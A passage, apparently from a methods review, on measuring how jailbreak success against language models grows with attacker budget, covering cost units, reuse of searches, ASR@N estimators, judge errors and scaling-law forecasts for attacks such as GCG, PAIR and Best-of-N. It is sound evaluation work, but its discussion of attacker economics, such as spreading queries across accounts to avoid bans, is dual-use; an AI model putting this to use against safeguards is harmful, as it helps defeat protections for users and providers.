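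| Target size (parameters) | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 490 TFLOPs | 805 TFLOPs |
| 70 billion | 840 TFLOPs | 840 TFLOPs |
| 140 billion | 1,540 TFLOPs | 910 TFLOPs |

Their other objection would remain even if the company published the model's size. At 70 billion parameters, the two attacks use equal computation, but A gives the provider ten chances to notice the attacker and B gives it only one, because the provider can't see the attacker's private calls. Combining both kinds of call into a single FLOP total treats them as interchangeable, when the attacker may have plenty of one and very little of the other.

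Ehghaghi and colleagues reply in part that FLOPs convert into energy, time or dollars through a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so rankings carry over. This holds if the same factor applies to the whole attack, but it can fail when the attacker pays a provider for the target and runs the attacker model on their own hardware. If a call to the target costs half a cent and a call to the attacker model costs a hundredth of a cent, A costs 5.1 cents and B about 1 cent, even though both use the same amount of computation.

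The two sides are mostly describing different attackers. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested open models, which an attacker can download and run privately with no account to lose, so computation is a sensible main unit. When people can reach a model only through the company's service, He and colleagues have the better case, and FLOPs are more useful as a second measurement for whatever the attacker runs privately.

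Even when researchers measure the budget in FLOPs, they disagree about which attacks are most efficient. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that rewrite prompts tend to use computation more efficiently than attacks based on optimisation. Boreiko and colleagues found that an optimisation attack called PRS did best, with an average success rate of 89% across ten models, against 13% for PAIR, which rewrites prompts. The studies covered different attacks and models, which may explain the disagreement. PRS also starts from prompts and strings that someone prepared earlier, and its FLOP total leaves out the work of finding them.

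### Searches paid for once and reused

Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a "zero-FLOPs attack" because the attacker only has to look one up. Like a count of attempts, the FLOPs total leaves out the original search for the jailbreaks, and a total in dollars or expert hours can too.

Testers can handle this by recording the search and the later uses separately. If a search costs S, each use costs u, and people use the result n times, then

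average cost per use = S/n + u

Boreiko and colleagues report that PRS searches against Llama 2 7B, each targeting a single request, took a median of 3.42 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 34,200 TFLOPs. If one of the resulting strings also worked on other requests, each reuse would take 7 TFLOPs on a 7-billion-parameter model processing 500 tokens.

| Number of uses | Search cost per use (TFLOPs) | Total cost per use (TFLOPs) |
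|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,200 | 34,207 |
| 10 | 3,420 | 3,427 |
| 100 | 342 | 349 |
| 1,000 | 34.2 | 41.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.42 | 10.4 |

S has to include any failed searches. If one search in four finds a working string and every search uses the same amount of the budget, finding one takes, on average, four times the budget of a single search.

Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made jailbreaks have limited value because developers are likely to patch them in newer models. In the formula, a patch limits n. If the developer blocks the string after 100 uses, the average stops falling at 349 TFLOPs instead of reaching 10. How fast developers find and fix jailbreaks therefore matters, but the prospect of a patch is a poor reason to leave the search out of the budget, since a few uses before the patch may be enough to cause serious harm. In tests by Davies and colleagues, the jailbreaks worked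 on questions that the search had never used, so one search could serve many requests immediately.

An attacker can also reuse a search method, which is harder to patch than any one string. *Claudini* (2026) had AI agents design new attack algorithms and compared them with existing ones at a fixed budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack. Against an open OpenAI model that screens text, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. Each trial run during design had a budget of 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so 100 trials used at most 10¹⁷, a third of the budget for one finished attack. That excludes the compute used by the agent itself, Claude Opus 4.6. Algorithms that the agents developed on small, unrelated models also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. An attacker who downloads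 such an algorithm needs compute to run it but doesn't have to repeat the design work.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a way to search with less compute. They ran GCG on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried the resulting strings on a different model with 8 billion parameters, where the success rate levelled off at only about 15%. The attacker could run the whole search privately on the smaller model. Counting only calls to the target model would therefore leave the search out of the budget, even though it accounts for much of the attack's FLOPs.

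Averaging over many uses is reasonable for money and computation, but less so for exposure. A search that needs 660,000 queries and serves 10,000 requests averages 66 queries per request. The attacker still has to make all 660,000 before the first use, and a ban halfway through leaves nothing to reuse. The average also doesn't help an attacker who lacks the resources for S at the start. Testers should therefore report S and u separately, and give an average only for a stated number of uses. For an attacker who downloads a published jailbreak, u is the relevant figure.

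### Matching the unit to the attacker

The best unit for the main axis is the one that measures the attacker's scarcest resource. For someone using a company's service under a real account, that is usually calls to the target model, preferably with flagged calls counted separately. For someone attacking a downloaded model, it is more likely to be FLOPs, or expert hours if they have plenty of hardware but little skill.

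Testers who are unsure which resource to count can compare what the attacker has with what the attack needs. For example, an attacker who wants to repeat the search against Constitutional Classifiers might have $1,000 and one account that the provider will ban after 2,000 queries. The money would pay for three searches, but the account would be banned after 0.3% of the first. Queries are the scarce resource here, so a curve plotted in dollars would badly overstate the danger from this attacker.

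The limiting resource can change if the attacker can trade one resource for another. At 2,000 queries per account, the search would need 330 accounts. If new accounts cost $10 each, they would add $3,300 to the $330 bill, and money would become the limit again. If each account required a different person's identity documents, the attacker might not be able to get enough of them at any price.

Different attackers are limited by different resources, so testers should report the other units alongside the main one. This takes little extra work if they log every call as it happens, with the model, the tokens in and out, the time, the price and whether the provider flagged it. They also need to record the hours people spent and any search done before the first counted attempt, because the call log won't include them.

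## Running the attack and estimating the curve

Before the first attempt, a tester chooses the harmful requests, the attack, the judge, the largest budget and the stopping rule. Each choice can change the curve, so a tester who adjusts any of them after seeing responses may end up measuring the adjustments instead of the safeguard.

As a baseline, the tester should also send every request unmodified, with the same settings and number of attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

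The judge needs a written definition of success, which many studies lack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five had developed their own. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When their judge scored a set of responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

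The stopping rule either ends work on a request at its first success or collects the full number of attempts regardless. Stopping early saves many calls, but the result then depends entirely on the judge being right. If the judge mistakenly marks an attempt as a success, there is no record of whether a later attempt would have worked. For attacks that only resample, running all the attempts is usually worthwhile because they also allow a more precise estimate of the curve.

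### Logging attempts and reading off the curve

Besides the resources each attempt used, the log should include the prompt, the response, its place in the sequence and the judge's score. Nguyen and colleagues would also keep failed calls and retries, and record which search each attempt belonged to if the attack runs several in parallel.

Failed calls to the judge can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. The evaluation software behind *Depth, Not Breadth* scored a response as safe whenever the call to the judge failed. The researchers therefore accepted a result only if it contained the expected 10,000 judged responses, the software had read every verdict normally, and the run had finished without an error.

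To get the curve, the tester adds up the resources used by each request's attempts, up to and including the first success. Suppose three attempts use 400, 900 and 700 tokens, and only the third succeeds. That request counts as broken at any budget of at least 3 attempts or, measured in tokens, at least 2,000. Requests that never broke stay in the ASR's denominator as censored results, which need more care when the tester wants an average cost in dollars.

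### The exact estimator

Estimating the curve from only the logged order of attempts wastes information if that order doesn't matter. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts at one request, and only the 4th and 71st succeed. The attack therefore succeeded within 10 attempts in the logged order. It would not have if the two successes had been the 40th and 71st attempts. All orders of these results were equally likely, so the tester can average over them.

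Let M be the number of stored attempts at a request and k the number that succeeded. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(M, N) ways to choose N of the stored attempts, and C(M − k, N) of those choices contain only failures. The chance that a random choice contains at least one success is therefore

ASR@N for one request = 1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

With M = 100, k = 2 and N = 10, the chance that the first success falls outside the chosen ten is 90/100. If it does, the chance that the second does too is 89/99. Their product is 80.9%, so the estimate is 19.1%. The code in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware-design programs, also multiplies one factor per success, which avoids calculating the enormous values of C. If fewer than N attempts failed, every choice of N attempts includes a success and the estimate is 100%.

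The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which used it to estimate how often at least one of several generated programs passes its tests. Substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N gives an estimate that is too low on average and can be far too low when M is small. The error is small in the example above, where this method gives 18.3%. But if the true p is 10%, the true chance of success within ten attempts is 65%. Over many tests of only ten attempts each, this method averages 49%, while the exact formula averages 65%.

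The tester applies the formula to each request separately and then averages. Here are three invented requests with 100 attempts each:

| Successes in 100 attempts | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 19.1% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Average | 17.3% | 39.7% | 66.7% |

The last column is the least reliable, because at N = M a single lucky success makes a request count as fully broken. *Depth, Not Breadth* repeated one experiment on Gemma-2-9B with a new random seed and different hardware. The success rate per attempt hardly changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the share of requests broken within 100 attempts fell from 15% to 8%. Each run had only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, so the number of different requests they fell on was largely luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the formula needs M to be reasonably large relative to N,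 so a tester who wants a stable ASR@100 should collect several hundred attempts per request. Estimating ASR for budgets larger than M requires a fitted distribution.

### Intervals from resampling requests

A different set of requests would have given a different curve, so the curve needs an interval around it, usually calculated with the bootstrap. The tester draws 200 requests at random with replacement from a test of 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the whole curve. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the values at each budget form the interval. To compare two attacks on the same requests, the tester uses the same draws for both and finds the interval for the difference.

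To compute a confidence interval, the tester should resample requests rather than individual responses, because 100 responses to one request carry little information about any other request. Near an ASR of 50%, the interval extends about 7 percentage points each way with 200 requests and about 14 with 50. More attempts at the same requests won't narrow it much.

Resampling the attempts within each request, as well as the requests themselves, can make the confidence interval badly wrong. *Depth, Not Breadth* used this method and then checked it on simulated data in which the true ASR@100 was 63.4%. The 95% interval contained the true value in only 4% of the simulated datasets. The interval ends up too low because redrawing the attempts can lose a request's only success but can't create one for a request that had none. Resampling only whole requests avoids this problem.

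If no request broke, every resample gives 0%, so neither version works. The tester can instead use an exact binomial upper limit, which is 3.6% for 0 broken requests out of 100.

### Attacks that learn

The exact estimator works for an attacker who keeps sampling in the same way. It doesn't work for an attack that learns from earlier responses, because the order of the attempts then matters. Suppose such an attack fails 90 times, revising its prompt after each refusal, and then succeeds on all of its last ten attempts. An attacker limited to ten attempts would have had no successes. But with M = 100, k = 10 and N = 10, the formula gives a 67% chance of at least one success, because most random choices of ten attempts include at least one of the last ten prompts, which the attack could not have written without the earlier failures.

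To measure an adaptive attack, the tester has to repeat the whole attack from the beginning several times per request. ASR@N is then the share of runs that succeeded within N attempts, averaged over requests. Nguyen and colleagues point out that collecting many responses in one run doesn't count as repeating the procedure. Adaptive attacks therefore take many responses to measure. For example, 20 runs of 50 attempts use 1,000 per request.

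Separate runs are independent, so the exact formula still applies, with runs in place of attempts. If 3 of the 20 runs succeed, an attacker who makes four fresh runs, or up to 200 attempts, has an estimated chance of success of 1 − C(17, 4)/C(20, 4) = 51%. This estimate assumes that the attacker starts again every 50 attempts. An attacker who continues a single search for 200 attempts may do better or worse, and the tester would need longer runs to find out. Some attacks also change with the budget, for example in how many searches they run side by side, so the tester should run these attacks separately at each budget.

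### Checking that the attempts differ

Even plain resampling may fail to produce different attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that one of its attacks, a version of CodeAttack, had made essentially the same attempt 100 times, which came to light during preparation for a larger experiment. The attack follows a fixed recipe, so it had used only one prompt per request. The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, had also been set to 0, so the responses differed only because of tiny numerical effects in the software serving the model. Nobody could have found the fault by reading the responses, because each one was genuine.

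They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by N and reporting the median over requests. After they raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the experiments, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main results. They treat a low median as a warning rather than an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same message also produces identical responses.

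Counting distinct prompts is also useful, because repeating a prompt may give the attacker new chances against the model but not against a filter. The fixed-recipe attack sent each prompt 100 times to LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that screens requests. The classifier let through all 100 copies for 10 requests, none for 86 and some for only 4. The fixed-recipe attack therefore got at least one copy through for 14 requests, compared with 53 for Best-of-N, which scrambled the letters differently each time.

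The test should also use the temperature of the deployed system. *Depth, Not Breadth* examined SAGE, a defence that has the model assess each request before answering it, on Llama-3.1-8B. Within 100 attempts, the fixed-recipe attack broke 59 of 100 requests at temperature 1 but only 16 at temperature 0. Without SAGE, it broke 96 at temperature 1 and 83 at temperature 0. A test at temperature 0 would make SAGE look much stronger than it is in a system that runs at temperature 1.

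### Judge errors add up

An attacker with more attempts gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge marks as successes. If the mistakes are independent, a request that never truly breaks still gets at least one false success in N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of f = 1% would count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts each, even if every response were harmless.

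Wan and colleagues published counts that give realistic values of f. They ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the responses as successes and 992 as failures. The last three columns below show the results of applying the formula to the error counts for four of the judges.

| Judge | False positives (of 992) | f | Real successes missed (of 48) | False success within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 100 |
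|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 0.6% | 21 | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 3 | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| Refusal-phrase search | 27 | 2.7% | 7 | 24% | 75% | 94% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 | 4.5% | 35 | 37% | 90% | 99% |

These projections are probably too high, because a judge's errors tend to recur on particular requests. OpenAI Moderation, for example, often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Such a judge wrongly counts some requests as broken after very few attempts and others hardly ever. One person also assigned all the labels, and other people might assign them differently.

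Missed successes matter less as the budget grows, provided the attack keeps succeeding and the judge doesn't miss the same kind of answer every time. The HarmBench classifier missed 44% of the real successes, but if it has an independent 56% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one of three successes 91% of the time. A judge with few false positives is therefore usually the better choice at large budgets, even if it misses more successes.

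*Depth, Not Breadth* shows the accumulation in real data. With LlamaGuard-3 protecting Llama-3.1-8B, one judge marked 0.23% of responses as successes and another marked 0.56%. Over 100 attempts per request, the first judge counted 16 out of 100 requests as broken and the second counted 25.

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues had two people check 400 responses that their automated judge had marked as successes. The people agreed with 59% of those from tests with a single response per request, and with 54% of those where the judge had marked only one of many responses to a request. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered PAIR's ASR@50 on Llama 3.1 8B from 36% to 34%. The correction is small because most broken requests had several responses marked as successes, and if the judge's mistakes are independent, it is unlikely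 to have been wrong about all of them. The correction may be too small, since the corrected single-response rates imply that people agreed with roughly 80% of the marked successes, not 59%.

The most practical remedy is to review the positives. A person or a stronger judge checks the first positive for each request and, if it is false, moves to the next. With 200 requests and 100 attempts each, this may take a few hundred checks instead of 20,000. These checks find the first successful attempt for each request, but the exact estimator needs a corrected k. To get that, the tester also has to review the remaining positives or a random sample of them.

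Requiring a second judge to agree can help if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each have a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01% of failed attempts, which gives a false success for 0.5% of requests after 50 failed attempts. In practice the judges will share some mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also advise against using the judge that guided the attack for the final scoring, because the search may have found useless responses that this judge counts as successes.

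A stricter definition of success also removes some doubtful cases. On Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, *Depth, Not Breadth* counted 67 of 100 requests as broken under its main definition, but only 24 when it required at least one response to contain specific, usable details.

### What zero successes prove

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success probability well above zero. Doctors face the same problem when an operation has caused no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons approximate the upper 95% limit on an event's probability as 3/n after n cases without the event, provided n is above 30. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the success probability at which n attempts in a row would all fail 5% of the time. For small p, the solution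 is close to 3/n.

If 300 attempts at one request all fail, the success probability could still be about 1% per attempt, which would give a 98% chance of at least one success within 400 attempts.

What the 1% limit applies to depends on how the 300 attempts are spread. If they were three attempts at each of 100 requests, it applies to the average over requests. An average of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, in which case 400 attempts at each would break about 98 of them. It could also mean that ten requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none, in which case the same number of attempts would break only those ten.

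Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test that finds no harm should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose the tester considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 independent trials with no harm, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%. Zero successes in a test of ordinary size are therefore good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

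By this rule, f must be below about 0.05% to keep false successes below 5% of requests over 100 attempts. To show that it meets this limit, a judge would have to label around 6,000 known failures without a single false positive. This difficulty is another reason to review the positives instead.

Published results of zero often lack the information needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts per challenge, depending on its complexity. If all five attempts at a challenge fail, the success probability per attempt could still be as high as 45%, and if all 30 fail, it could be as high as about 10%. A reported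 0% may also be a small number rounded down.

### Improving the prompt or asking again

A tester with a fixed compute budget also has to decide how to divide it between improving prompts and collecting more responses to existing ones. Beyer and colleagues studied this choice with five published attacks, four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and 100 requests from HarmBench.

They ran each attack in its usual form, stored every intermediate prompt, and then sampled many responses to each. From this log, which involved more than five billion generated tokens, they could work out what would have happened if the attack had stopped refining its prompt earlier and sampled more responses instead. This works because the extra responses never influenced the search.

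Improving a prompt took far more computation than sampling another response to it. On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step took about 92 times as much computation as one more 256-token response. The ratio was 35 for PAIR and 392 for the most compute-intensive attack. GCG normally collects only one response, but an attacker who skips 5 of 250 steps, or 2% of the computation, can collect about 460 more responses for the same total computation.

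Collecting more responses raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points at the same compute budget. In the best cases, the attack reached the original success rate with about a hundredth of the compute. Matching the original level of harm with the least compute took 100 to 200 responses, and higher levels took more. Collecting the responses at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the search.

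Beyer and colleagues found that optimisation mostly made models refuse less often and didn't make the answers they gave more harmful. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as they went on. The other attacks' later prompts were often no better than their first, which means much of the computation used to optimise them was wasted.

But repeating a request isn't enough by itself. On Llama 3.1 8B, 50 responses to each unmodified request gave an ASR of 46%, and 1,000 responses gave 65%. A version of GCG designed to draw out varied responses reached 84% with 250 steps and 50 responses. This was higher than standard GCG's 79% with 50 responses, though standard GCG did better when only one response was drawn, at 37% against 29%.

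The ranking of the models also changed with the number of responses per request. After 250 steps of standard GCG, the attack success rate with one response was 20% for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it was 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. A tester who followed the usual practice of collecting one response would have picked Gemma, the more vulnerable model at 50 responses, for a setting where attackers can ask repeatedly.

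A success-compute curve should come with a statement of how compute was split between searching and sampling, and ideally it should use the best split at each budget. Testers should choose the splits using requests that are not in the test set, because picking the highest of many curves on the test requests favours lucky results. The best split differs between attackers. For example, an attacker who fears a ban may prefer to use more compute on private search and send fewer prompts.

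## Predicting success beyond the tested budget

A tester who makes 100 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests collects 20,000 responses. At 10,000 attempts per request, the total rises to two million, which few testers can collect. An attacker who cares about only one of the requests needs only 10,000. The exact estimator works only up to the number of attempts stored for each request, so predicting success at larger budgets requires assuming a shape for the curve of success against attempts.

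Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, suggested one. They attacked eight systems by scrambling letters and changing capitals at random, with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. The success rates came close to following

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. The left side is 0 when every request has broken, and it is larger when the success rate is lower. A relationship like this, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another, is called a power law. It forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so it is easy to extend.

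Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. Those two points imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts multiply −log(ASR) by about 0.53. If the law continued to hold, the success rate would be about 88% at 100,000 attempts.

Hughes and colleagues checked the law by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000. The predictions were wrong by 4.4 percentage points on average. The average error was 6.3 points for the image version of the attack and 2.5 points for the speech version, both with a maximum of 7,200 attempts. The predictions were consistently too low for models on which the attack reached a high success rate. Some curves flattened at large budgets, partly because of how successes were judged. The attack made no more attempts at a request once the automated judge reported a success, so when people later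 overruled the judge, there were no further attempts to count.

### Why the average curve rises slowly

If each attempt at a request has a fixed success probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially rather than as a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and found this exponential pattern for each request. The power law appeared only when they averaged over requests.

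The reason is that requests differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a test set has four groups of equal size, with success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. The average is 2.8%. This table compares that set with one in which every request has a 2.8% chance:

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, four groups | 2.8% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |
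| ASR, all requests equal | 2.8% | 25% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

In the mixed set, attacks break nearly all of the easiest group within 100 attempts and nearly all of the next group within 1,000. From 10 attempts on, each tenfold increase in the budget breaks most of one more group, so the success rate rises by about 25 percentage points each time.

Real test sets have a continuous range of difficulties. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across requests, meaning that f(p) is high where many requests have probabilities close to p. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over that density:

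1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is nearly 1 if p is far below 1/N and nearly 0 if p is far above it. So the integral is roughly the share of requests whose success probability is below 1/N. After 1,000 attempts, almost all the unbroken requests have probabilities below a few tenths of a percent, and the shape of f(p) above that has little effect on the integral.

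Now suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) near zero, for some constants C and b. For large N, the integral becomes

1 − ASR@N ≈ C ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which is just a number once b is fixed. When the success rate is near 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the power law that Hughes and colleagues found. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this result and, under mild conditions, its converse, so a true power law in N requires this kind of density near zero.

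The exponent b describes how common very hard requests are. If b is 0.3, about half as many requests have a success probability below 0.01% as below 0.1%. If b is 1, only a tenth as many do, and the curve approaches 100% much faster. One model in the Best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, broke faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the budget, so the model had no tail of very hard requests to slow the curve.

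They also recommend fitting the distribution of success probabilities instead of drawing a line through the success curve. A tester with 100 attempts per request can't measure a probability far below 1%, but can count the requests that had no successes and choose a distribution that puts the right share of requests in that range. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method reduced the relative error about tenfold, or equivalently, reached the same error with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. On real data with many attempts, the two methods gave similar exponents, though they agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems.

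### Forecasting from a Beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

The parameter α controls the shape near zero and β the shape near one. Putting this density into the integral gives, for large N,

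1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

so α takes the place of b. The approximation is good once N is much larger than β. For smaller budgets, Feng and colleagues replace N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. This matters in some of their own results. In one, the fitted β was 16, and the correction changes an N of 100 to about 116.

To fit the distribution, the tester makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes, k. For any choice of α and β, the probability of seeing k successes is

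P(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k attempts out of n, and B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software can calculate. The software searches for the α and β that make the counts for all the requests, taken together, as probable as possible.

A simpler method is to put each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a request had no successes in 100 attempts, this method would predict zero chance of success at any budget. The Beta fit treats the same result as evidence that the probability is small.

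Feng and colleagues got their best results in most cases by starting from the measured success rate at n attempts and using only α from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

The anchored estimator takes the share of requests that remained unbroken in the test and multiplies it by 10^(−α) for every tenfold increase in the budget.

For example, suppose an attack breaks 40% of requests within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. The unbroken share is 60%, and 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, so about 30% should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and the forecast is 70%. If all the requests were equally hard, the unbroken share would be 0.6^10, or 0.6%, and the forecast would be 99.4%. The forecast also depends on α:

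| Assumption | 100 attempts (measured) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 40% | 62% | 76% | 85% |
| α = 0.3 | 40% | 70% | 85% | 92% |
| α = 0.4 | 40% | 76% | 90% | 96% |
| All requests equally hard | 40% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

Small errors in α have fairly little effect on the predicted success rate, but they can greatly change the budget needed to reach a given rate. In this example, reaching 95% takes about 25 million attempts per request if α is 0.2, 400,000 if it is 0.3, and 50,000 if it is 0.4. Feng and colleagues predicted such budgets to within about 20%, but they started from 200 attempts and the true budgets were all below 500. They also write that risk grows quickly when α is small, but by their own formula it grows slowly.

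Testing more requests usually improves the estimate of α more than making extra attempts at the same ones. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Public test sets rarely have that many suitable requests, and a tester who has already used them all can only make more attempts at each.

They tested the forecasts on the 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues had used. There were three attacks: the random text changes from Best-of-N; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings that weaken refusals; and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests. With two target models and two judges, this made twelve combinations. For each one they collected 10,000 responses per request to establish the true curve, then used 100 of them to predict ASR@1000. These are the results for four of the combinations,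 all with the same judge:

| Attack and target | True ASR@1000 | Anchored forecast | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The anchored forecast was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across all twelve cases, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's introduction gives the anchored forecast's average error as 1.25 points, but the twelve errors the paper reports average 1.66.

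This is an impressive result for so little data, though errors in percentage points look small when the true rate is near 100%. For Jailbreak-R1 on Llama, the forecast left 3.6% of requests unbroken, almost three times the true figure of 1.3%. Nine of the twelve forecasts of attack success were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to forecast too low, which is more worrying than the reverse because it makes a safeguard look stronger than it is.

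The fitted α also helps explain why the ranking of attacks can change as the budget grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than random text changes with one attempt but fell behind by the fifteenth. Its α was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the random changes. ADV-LLM broke the easy requests quickly and then made little progress on the rest.

### Disagreement over the shape

The Beta forecast assumes that α stays the same at every large budget. Two papers from 2026 challenge this, for different reasons.

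Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. When they sent harmful requests to small open models without any added text, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, k. When they added strings found by GCG or AutoDAN, another automated search, it fell faster, roughly as

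1 − ASR@k ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

The exponential factor e^(−μk) comes from the hardest requests. Without the strings, some requests have success probabilities extremely close to zero. Halder and colleagues propose that a strong attack raises the success probability of even the hardest request to some minimum, which is close to μ when μ is small. Once k is well above 1/μ, the attack quickly succeeds on the remaining requests. On a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve under attack stayed close to a power law.

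A minimum probability could make a forecast badly wrong without being visible in the test. In the example above, suppose μ is 0.001, so even the hardest request succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Over the first 100 attempts, the exponential factor reduces the unbroken share by only about a tenth. But with α still at 0.3, the success rate would be 88% instead of 70% at 1,000 attempts, and almost 100% instead of 85% at 10,000.

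In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no fixed power law, and that the exponential change may come from using too few requests. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing an energy barrier. Here each request has a barrier, and the chance of a harmful response is e raised to minus the barrier's height. If the heights follow a bell curve across requests, very hard requests become rare faster than under any power law, so the exponent keeps rising as the budget grows. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. An exponent of 2 means that ten times as many attempts leave a hundredth as many requests unbroken.

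In this account, the curve becomes exponential because every finite test set has a hardest request. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve depends on that request alone, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets from 400 requests. The curves for larger subsets left the predicted path at larger budgets, as the explanation implies.

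This doesn't settle the matter, because Biroli's attacks mostly added random noise to numerical inputs. The model doesn't cover searches such as GCG, though it might apply to repeated attempts with a finished string. Halder and colleagues could be right that such strings raise the minimum probability, even if small test sets produce a similar bend in other experiments. Repeating the GCG experiment with many more requests would help to distinguish these explanations. If the bend moved to larger budgets, the number of requests would be the likely cause, but if it stayed put, the attack probably does set a minimum.

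Judge errors could also produce the bend. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, every request appears to have a success probability of at least 1%, and the curve ends in an exponential even if some requests never actually succeed. In a blind check of one model's responses, a person agreed with only 14% of the successes reported by Biroli's main judge, a small classifier called Granite Guardian, compared with 79% of those reported by the HarmBench classifier. On that model, the hardest request began to dominate the curve at about 100 attempts with Granite Guardian, but still hadn't by 10,000 with the HarmBench classifier. A stricter judge also finds fewer real successes, so false positives may explain only part of the gap.

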